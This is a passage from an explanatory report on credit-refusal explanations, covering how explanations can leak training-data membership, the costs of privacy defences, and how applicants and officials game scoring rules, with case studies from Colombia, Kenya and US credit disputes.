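| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |

A large gap between the two accuracies is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training records that don't apply to anyone else. The attack failed on the two datasets where there was little overfitting. But overfitting wasn't enough for the attack to work on photographs, because gradients varied too much from one photograph to another. Explanations added nothing when the attacker already knew how large the model's error was for each record.

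Explanations that cite training examples leak far more. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a decision by listing the training records that influenced it most. They trained simple models on 2,000 records at a time and requested an explanation of the model's decision on each one. The record often appeared in its own explanation, which proves that it was in the training data.

| Data | Top record listed | Top 5 listed | Top 10 listed |
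|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Diabetes patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |

People from groups that were small in the data were often, but not always, at greater risk. Among the diabetes patients, a list of five records revealed every child under ten, compared with 63% of patients overall. In the census data, it revealed 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people but only 16% of Black people, compared with 21% of people overall.

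An attacker can also use explanations that cite real people's records to collect data on people they have never heard of. With carefully chosen queries, Shokri and colleagues recovered 1,790 of 1,800 records from a set of processed images, but only about 4% to 5% of the census and hospital records. Lenders should not cite real past customers in their letters, even with the names removed.

### Attacks from 2026

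Shokri and colleagues could not beat guessing with LIME and suspected that nobody would. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, have since done so by using more of the explanation. From the weights, *e*, and the constant, *b*, of LIME's simple local model, the attacker can calculate the distance to the border directly:

d = |e · x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

The attack requires one explanation per target and about 30 records whose membership the attacker already knows, perhaps from a leak. The attacker uses these records to find out whether members have longer or shorter distances, so shadow models aren't needed. The attack's success rate reached 0.95 in the best case across six datasets. But the attacker needs every weight and the constant, and an adverse action notice that names four factors contains neither.

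Babaei and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't require access to the model, so limiting queries does not stop it. The attacker collects counterfactuals that a lender gave to other people and has 500 reference records from the same population. If the counterfactuals cluster around the target more than the reference records do, she was probably in the training data. With home equity records, the attack identified 4.7% of the people in the training data, with a 1% false alarm rate, when the lender released real records as counterfactuals, but only 0.9% when the lender used Wachter and colleagues' formula. On a dataset of nearly 200,000 census records, it never identified more than 1.8%.

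An attack's high success rate doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. *SoK* recommends comparing each attack with the same attack minus the explanation, and notes that one of the strongest attacks on image models owed part of its success to a better way of querying them. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and found that counterfactuals raised its attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. That test used brainwave recordings, so the result may not apply to credit files.

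### What the defences cost

A lender can avoid citing real people by using averages or invented profiles, but these make the comparison less relevant. The leading reason for a decision can depend on the comparison group, so a broad average that protects privacy can also lead an applicant to check the wrong part of her file. Invented profiles can still leak personal data, and a generative model produced the worst leak in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests.

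An explanation can sometimes protect privacy and still be useful. On the home equity data, Wachter and colleagues' formula released no real records and suggested smaller changes than the other methods, but it found no valid counterfactual for about 8% of people.

Reducing overfitting is the defence with the fewest drawbacks, because memorizing old customers' data does not help a model judge new customers. It does not guarantee protection, though, and unusual records may remain exposed.

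Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It adds randomness so that no single record can change the chance of any explanation by much. If *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ in one person's record, then for every possible explanation *s*:

Pr(s from D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(s from D′)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if a recourse method meets this condition, no attacker's average accuracy on members and non-members can exceed:

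½ + (1 − e^−ε) / 2

The limit is 55% when ε is 0.1, 82% when ε is 1, and 98% when ε is 3. A lender that advertises "differential privacy" with a large ε is therefore promising very little privacy protection.

Strong protection can make the model less accurate. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% with ε at 1 and to 90% with ε at 10. The counterfactuals stayed about as close to people's data as before, but a close counterfactual does little to help someone the less accurate model has wrongly refused. The benefit was also inconsistent. With ε at 3, the attack using counterfactuals was right 79% of the time, slightly more often than against the unprotected model.

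Private training also doesn't protect people when an explanation draws on the original records. A bank could train its model with differential privacy and still expose the dental assistant by naming her as Reed's nearest approved applicant. The explanation needs its own protection, which *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) addresses for recourse. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) notes that earlier work on private counterfactuals covered only logistic regression. That limit matters less in credit than elsewhere because many credit scorecards are logistic regressions.

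Lenders could instead alter the attributions. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) added noise, capped extreme values and masked parts of the explanations, which cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost no more than 3.3% of their usefulness on average, but the tests covered only images and measured usefulness by technical scores. On a credit notice, even a little noise could push the fourth most important factor off a list of four. Regulation B requires the principal reasons to be accurate, so an American lender should not randomize them.

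### The risk at each level of detail

Attackers in these studies can submit anyone's record. To attack Reed's record at her bank, someone would have to apply in her name or obtain her letter. Reed would learn nothing new by attacking her own record, since she presumably knows whether she was a customer.

| Level of detail | What it could reveal about other people | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Almost nothing from a single notice | Very low |
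| 2 | Nothing, if the notice gives only the applicant's own values | Very low |
| 3 | A real applicant's data, if the lender copies them; otherwise a weak sign of membership | High if copied, otherwise low |
| 4 | Little from a scorecard's points; possibly membership from a complex model's full attributions | Low for scorecards, uncertain for complex models |
| 5 | Little from a scorecard and the applicant's own entries; a great deal if checking the result requires other people's records | Low or high, depending on the records |

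Other people's privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the number of inquiries the bank counted or a generated sentence saying how many it would have accepted. The list of scores that the expert in CK's case wanted her to have would reveal other people's data, so there is good reason to withhold it from her and let a court or an independent expert check it instead.

An online tool that let anyone enter a complete record and see a counterfactual would raise the risk at level 3, because an attacker would no longer need to impersonate the target. Requiring people to log in and letting them change only disputed entries would restore most of that protection.

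### Impostors and informants

More detailed explanations also put the applicant's own data at risk, because an impostor who requests one may receive her income, debts and address. This risk starts at level 2 and is greater under laws like Colorado's, which will entitle customers to see all the data behind a refusal. Protecting the training data doesn't prevent this, because the impostor wants the applicant's own file, which may not be in the training data if she has never been a customer.

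Leaving out Reed's values may not keep them private if the explanation includes exact attributions. Suppose a stolen letter shows that inquiries lowered her score by 25 points compared with a reference profile that has two. If each inquiry lowers the score by 5 points, the thief can work out that she had seven. *SoK* describes a more general version of this attack, which researchers demonstrated on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Lenders should check identity before they disclose anything, and limit who can open stored explanations and how long they keep them. A vaguer letter would also reveal less to a thief, but it would deprive the applicant of the detail she needs to find a mistake.

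An explanation can also reveal who supplied information about the person contesting the decision. In credit, the source is usually a company, and the law already requires the lender to name the credit bureau. In a benefits case, the source may be a neighbor or relative who fears retaliation. Under the Idaho court's rule, assessors must explain any comments they relied on, and that explanation could identify the person who made them.

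An agency can often disclose what an informant said without naming the informant. If it tells a participant, "Someone who knows you reported that you now dress without help," she can dispute the report, though she may guess who made it. Sometimes she also needs the name, for example to show that the informant has a grudge or hasn't seen her for years. The agency could then give the name to the hearing officer, who can question the informant in private and decide whether the participant needs the name to make her case.

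## When applicants game what they are told

Suppose Paul Novak's bank tells him that it would have approved his loan if his card balances had been below $500. He could pay off his cards for good, or he could borrow from his brother to clear them just before the card companies report his balances to the credit bureau, then run them up again afterwards to repay him. Either way his score rises above the pass mark, but only paying off the debt for good makes him a better risk. If he only shifts the debt to his brother briefly, he ends up owing as much as before, and the bank lends to someone it meant to refuse.

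The scorecard uses only the reported balance, so it gives the same points for moving the debt (gaming) as for paying it off (improvement). Lenders and credit agencies often cite gaming as a reason to explain less, as SCHUFA did before it published its formula. But the harm an explanation does depends a great deal on how easily people can fake the factor it mentions.

### A model of faking

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015). Their example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody will read to improve their child's chance of admission.

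The model has two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their data from *x* to *x′*. They choose the *x′* that maximizes:

gain from approval at x′ − c(x, x′)

Here *c* is the cost of the change. The decision-maker wants a rule that gives people the result they deserved on their original data, *x*, after they have made their changes. (Hardt and colleagues count refusal as −1 and approval as 1, so approval is worth 2 in their version. The example below uses 1.)

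Suppose approval is worth 1 to every applicant and each point on the scorecard costs 0.02 to fake. Novak is 35 points short of the pass mark of 200, so faking costs him 0.70 and leaves him 0.30 better off. Someone 60 points short would have to spend 1.20, which is more than approval is worth, so they don't fake. Anyone less than 50 points short will fake the difference.

The bank can raise the pass mark to 250 in response. Novak would now have to fake 85 points at a cost of 1.70, so he gives up. An applicant with an honest score of 210 can still get credit by faking 40 points for 0.80. If everyone can fake at the same price, the new pass mark separates good applicants from weak ones as well as the old one did before anyone cheated. But good applicants with honest scores below 250 now have to pay for faking to get credit they already deserved.

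But not every applicant can fake. Novak's brother, for example, may have no money to lend. Suppose 100 weak applicants have honest scores between 150 and 200, 100 good applicants have honest scores between 200 and 250, and half of each group can fake.

| Pass mark | Weak applicants approved | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 50 |

The bank makes 50 mistakes either way. Raising the pass mark only shifts the harm from the bank to good applicants who can't or won't fake. The bank may prefer this, since an unpaid loan usually costs it more than a lost customer. Honest applicants therefore have their own reasons to want a scorecard that is hard to game.

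A rule that ignores gaming can become little better than guessing. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats one of Hardt and colleagues' tests and reports that such a rule's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could change their data, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best rule is easy to find in the example because each point costs the same to fake. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs of this general kind. They also prove that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no efficient method can come close to the best rule for every kind of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a rule that no small adjustment would improve is hard to find in general.

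### Rules that reward real effort

This model treats every change as fake, so it can't distinguish Novak's two ways of clearing his cards. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can get people to put in the kind of effort the decision-maker wants. They find that it can't if people could improve their measured results by switching that effort to something else.

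Suppose hiding $1,000 of card debt for a day costs $100 in fees. With $100 to spend, Novak can lower his reported balance by $100 if he pays off debt, or by $1,000 if he hides it. Hiding debt therefore helps him more under any rule that rewards a low balance on a single day. Giving more points for low balances would only make hiding more attractive.

The bank could instead use the average of twelve monthly balances. If Novak pays off $100 and keeps it paid off, all twelve figures fall by $100, and so does the average. If he spends the $100 on hiding debt for one day, one figure falls by $1,000 and the average by $83. Real repayment is now the better use of his money, even if the bank publishes the rule. But the bank has to wait a year for a full set of figures, which delays people who have paid off their debts.

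### When secrecy hurts the lender

A lender could keep its rule secret instead of changing it. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also increase the lender's own errors, and calls this increase the "price of opacity".

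Keeping a pass mark secret can hurt both a lender and its applicants when the lender has already raised the mark to allow for gaming. Suppose a bank raises its mark to 250 but keeps it secret, and applicants read on an online forum that it is about 230. Someone with an honest score of 210 fakes 20 points, reaches 230 and is refused. Someone with 235 thinks she will pass, changes nothing and is also refused. The bank wanted both as customers, and both would have reached 250 if they had known the mark.

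Secrecy works better for a bank that has left its pass mark at 200. If applicants believe the mark is 180, Novak fakes only 15 points and the bank correctly refuses him. If he knew the true mark, he would fake 35 points and get the card.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, secrecy causes more errors than disclosure if the number of people who fail only because they guessed the rule wrong is more than twice the number of errors the known rule makes. Suppose a known rule gets 3% of cases wrong, and secrecy makes another 10% of people fail because they misjudge it. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be people who deserved refusal, since all of them would have been errors under the known rule. Secrecy therefore prevents at most 3 errors per 100 applicants and adds at least 7.

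Most refusal letters reveal some of the decision rule but not all of it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who know only part of a rule, or who don't know how a change in one factor will affect another. It assumes they put in enough effort to be reasonably confident of passing.

On that assumption, a vague letter could discourage improvement more than gaming. If Novak knows only that "card balances" counted against him, he has to pay off extra to be safe. Borrowing from his brother to clear every card for a day would cost little more than borrowing to clear most of them, but paying off every card for good might take him another year. This is a prediction from theory, and the field evidence does not test it directly because it compares rules that people knew with rules they did not.

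### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began giving families a poverty score from 0, the poorest, to 100. The score combined answers to about 24 questions on subjects such as housing, utilities, schooling and income. In cities, families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

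Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to these officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below the limit than just above it, and the difference grew over time. The paper found no reliable difference before 1998.

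They then looked for innocent explanations. The formula does not naturally produce more scores just below 47 than just above it. A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but national household surveys from 1997 and 2003 showed no jump at the limit. The neighborhoods that officials visited also did not become poorer over time.

The records also contained direct signs that answers had been made up. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers suspiciously matched those of others interviewed in the same town and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the limit, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, yet the records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them, and a score of 31.

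Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. They mainly suspect local politicians looking for votes. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. Families may have cheated too, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview, but families could not have arranged the 45,000 identical interviews.

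The case is therefore weaker evidence against explaining decisions to applicants than it first appears. Colombia gave the formula to the people who entered the data, but Novak can't enter a new payment history in his credit file, however much he knows about the scorecard. Around the same time, families were also learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, so the release of the formula may not explain the whole jump. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover stress incentives as well as information.

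Knowing the formula also helped expose the cheating. Camacho and Conover used it to recompute people's scores from their recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so officials had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. They also found four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret. That makes it harder to aim just below the limit, but an official can still guess that a dirt floor lowers the score. Camacho and Conover also recommend heavier penalties and better detection, and they cite a study that found individuals manipulating the new system too. They add that the cheating may have done some good if it helped families in need whom the score had failed to identify as poor.

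### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to based on how people use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how disclosure affects this kind of rule. The researchers worked with a research center in Nairobi to build an app that recorded phone use but not the content of calls or messages, and 1,557 people installed it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people whose phone use looked like that of a certain type of person.

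In some weeks of the experiment, participants had no reason to change their behavior, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them to change one thing, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. The researchers used their responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to fake. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, then about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell them the rule it used. Those who were told saw the weight on each behavior and could use a calculator in the app to see how much they would earn by behaving differently.

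Half of the comparison was an ordinary machine-learning rule, and the other half was a rule designed to resist gaming. The resistant rule assumes that the cost of a change rises with its square, so that for each behavior an average person will choose:

change = weight ÷ cost of faking

Under the ordinary rule for high earners, each text sent lowered the reward by 0.395 cents and the cost of faking was 0.035, so the formula predicts that people will send about 11 fewer texts a week. Each call made raised the reward by 0.625 cents, but the cost of faking was 0.591, so the formula predicts only about one more call a week. The resistant rule cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents, which reduces the predicted change to about three fewer texts a week, and kept most of the weight on calls.

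The table shows the typical error in dollars, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Rule | Hidden from participants | Disclosed to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Designed to resist gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure made the ordinary rule 23% less accurate. The resistant rule's error rose by 13% when participants learned it, so its design prevented much of the loss of accuracy but not all of it. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from transparency at about 8% with the resistant rule, but that figure compares the disclosed resistant rule with the hidden ordinary rule.

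These results are imprecise because each figure rests on between 216 and 252 weekly results, and participants' behavior varied a great deal from week to week. The rules were also poor predictors of income to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in it. People might put more effort into gaming a rule to get a loan than to win a $10 prize. The experiment compared a hidden rule with one that came with its weights and a calculator, which is far more than any American refusal letter contains. Nobody in the study learned only the names of the factors, or only one change that would have been enough to alter the outcome.

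The estimates of how hard each behavior is to fake may be the most useful part for lenders. Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were generally easier to fake than incoming ones. Simple averages, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than measures of how much the length varied. Gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th. These differences between people distort a ranking the most, because a change that everyone makes equally leaves people in the same order.

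A lender may be able to find out which of its factors are easy to fake without running an experiment. The researchers asked 177 people, from economists to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs of faking implied by their predictions were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. A lender could ask its staff to make similar predictions before it decides what to disclose.

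Gaming can make a rule more accurate if the people who are best at it are also the applicants the lender wants. An applicant who is organized enough to plan around a reporting date might also be more likely to pay on time. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that gaming can improve accuracy, but lenders should not assume that it will.

### Buying a place on someone else's card

People try to game credit scores even before they receive a refusal letter. A quick search by Björkegren and colleagues suggested that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

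One method is to become an authorized user, someone who may use a cardholder's card but isn't responsible for the debt. The card's whole history can then appear in that person's credit file. Parents and spouses often help a relative with little credit history this way, but some companies sell places on strangers' cards. The buyer usually never receives the card.

Suppose Novak pays to join a 15-year-old account with a high limit and a small balance. This improves two of his weak factors, the length of his credit history and his balances relative to his limits, even though his own borrowing hasn't changed. A scorecard that ignored all such accounts would also ignore the records of spouses who really do share a card and help pay for it. A scorecard could instead count such an account fully only when other evidence, such as a shared address, suggests a real relationship. That would stop many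 purchases, but it would also penalize a student who shares a card with parents in another city.

A notice that lists "length of credit history" could lead someone to buy a place on someone else's older credit account. But the factor is so well known that companies selling these places hardly need the notice to find customers. Leaving the factor out would mostly hurt people whose file gives the wrong opening date for an account.

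### Mass disputes

Applicants can also raise a score by getting accurate but damaging entries deleted, since a credit bureau has to delete disputed items it cannot verify in time. Credit repair firms often use automated systems to dispute every negative item, which can clog the bureaus' investigations and get accurate entries removed, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. If a bureau failed to verify one accurate item in ten by the deadline, a firm that disputed five such items would have a 41% chance of getting at least one deleted.

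Many disputes also reach the CFPB, which passes complaints to the companies concerned. It received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88% were about credit or consumer reporting.

The CFPB thinks much of the increase in complaints comes from abuse. In a June 2026 statement, it blames credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for people, and new businesses that raise scores by disputing accurate information. It says the increase delays its response to legitimate complaints.

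The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Since February 2026, people have had to confirm that their complaint is truthful and that they have already disputed the problem with the credit bureau, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone complaining for someone else must say so. The CFPB also plans to check addresses and is considering a new category that would let companies return complaints from users who seem to be abusing the system.

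These steps resemble the bank's decision to raise its pass mark. A credit repair firm can automate most of them, while someone with a real error but no mobile phone has to complain by mail or telephone.

### How many of the complaints are genuine

Consumer advocates reject the CFPB's account. NCLC objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the agency gave no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to tell abuse from legitimate complaints. NCLC's Chi Chi Wu, quoted by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, adds that the law creating the CFPB does not require people to go to a credit bureau first.

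Credit reports contain enough errors to produce millions of honest complaints. In the Federal Trade Commission's study, about one person in five had a report that a bureau changed after a dispute, which would mean tens of millions of Americans. Errors probably did not double in one year, so they do not explain why complaints did. But people may be learning about the system, and the count exaggerates the number of people involved. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission, so an error that appears at all three national bureaus can produce three complaints.

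The outcomes are ambiguous too. Companies reported giving non-monetary help, such as a correction, in 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received in 2025. The three national bureaus did so about 2.1 million times, up from 1.3 million in 2024. These figures don't reliably show how many complaints were justified, because a bureau may delete an accurate entry that it can't verify in time, and the CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary help.

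The evidence of abuse has a similar weakness. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud and about 63,000 because an unauthorized third party was involved, together roughly 9% of the complaints the CFPB sent out. But one national bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. That bureau probably suspects people much more readily than its competitors do, since it is unlikely to have attracted nearly all the fraud.

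The bureaus also disagree about who has already filed a dispute, which the CFPB now requires before a consumer can complain. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers complaints up to June 2025 about incorrect information or a bureau's investigation. About 90% of consumers said they had tried to fix the problem with the bureau first. Experian's records generally matched these claims, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% of them and TransUnion about 30%. Consumers' honesty is unlikely to vary this much between bureaus. If the bureaus' records determine which complaints count, many people who did dispute first could be turned away.

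Identical wording is not a reliable test either. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and the CFPB has acknowledged that this is a problem when consumers use tools such as ChatGPT to write them. People with real errors and people with invented ones may ask the same chatbot for help and send nearly the same letter. The bureaus also reuse text, and have sent some identical or nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times.

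A better test would be for an independent reviewer to take a random sample of complaints, ask the original lenders for their records, and count how many of the disputed entries were wrong. The CFPB could then estimate how much of the increase is abuse and see whether its new requirements deter false complaints more than true ones.

Making lenders' notices vaguer would do little to stop mass disputes. A firm that challenges every negative item doesn't need to know which ones led to a refusal, and it can find them all in the free credit report. More detail might reduce pointless disputes. If Dana Reed knew that correcting two inquiries would still leave her below the pass mark, she would have less reason to pay a firm to dispute them.

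### Factors and details that invite gaming

The factors most open to gaming are those that people can change easily, temporarily, and without affecting their ability to repay. Lenders can often replace these factors with ones that are harder to fake.

| Factor | Cheap way to game it | Harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Card balance on one reporting date | Move the debt for a day | Average balance over a year |
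| Length of credit history | Buy a place on a stranger's old card | Age of accounts the applicant must repay |
| Recent inquiries | Wait a few months before applying | Number of loans recently opened |
| Late payments | Dispute accurate entries in bulk | The same entries, if lenders verify them quickly |
| Texts sent | Send fewer texts | How much call lengths vary |

Each replacement has a drawback. Counting only accounts that the applicant must repay would hurt some spouses, and few people would understand why the variation in their call lengths should affect a loan.

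The level of detail matters less for factors that are hard to fake. A level 1 notice names a factor that most people could have guessed. Naming an unusual factor reveals more, since a customer who learns that pawn shop purchases count against her can start paying there in cash. But an American lender must name its principal reasons anyway, so it should not rely on a factor that works only while secret.

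Level 2 gives applicants almost no extra help with gaming the system, because it shows Reed the bank's figures about her but not how to fake better ones. The risk of gaming is therefore a very weak reason to withhold those figures.

Level 3 is more useful to an applicant who wants to game the decision because it gives him a target. Novak learns that he must get his balances below $500, so he can borrow exactly enough to do that. A lender can reduce this risk by measuring something lasting and stating the target in the same terms, such as "an average balance below $500 over the past six months". The lender has to change the scorecard first, or the explanation will be false.

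Level 4 shows Novak the points for every factor, so he can work out which ones would gain him the most points for the least effort and fake only those. On an ordinary scorecard, level 5 adds little to this. The risk at both levels is greatest when a lender publishes the points before people apply, as SCHUFA now does. The Kenyan results suggest that lenders should test their factors for gaming before they publish, and expect to lose some accuracy even then.

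Lenders could measure how often their explanations lead to gaming. A bank could send applicants either a level 1 or a level 3 letter at random, then track defaults among those who reapply and pass. Suppose 5% of those who got level 1 letters later default. If about 5% of those who got level 3 letters also default, the extra detail has helped people qualify without making the bank's loans riskier. If 9% do, many of them probably moved their debts for a day, and the bank should look first at the factor they manipulated.
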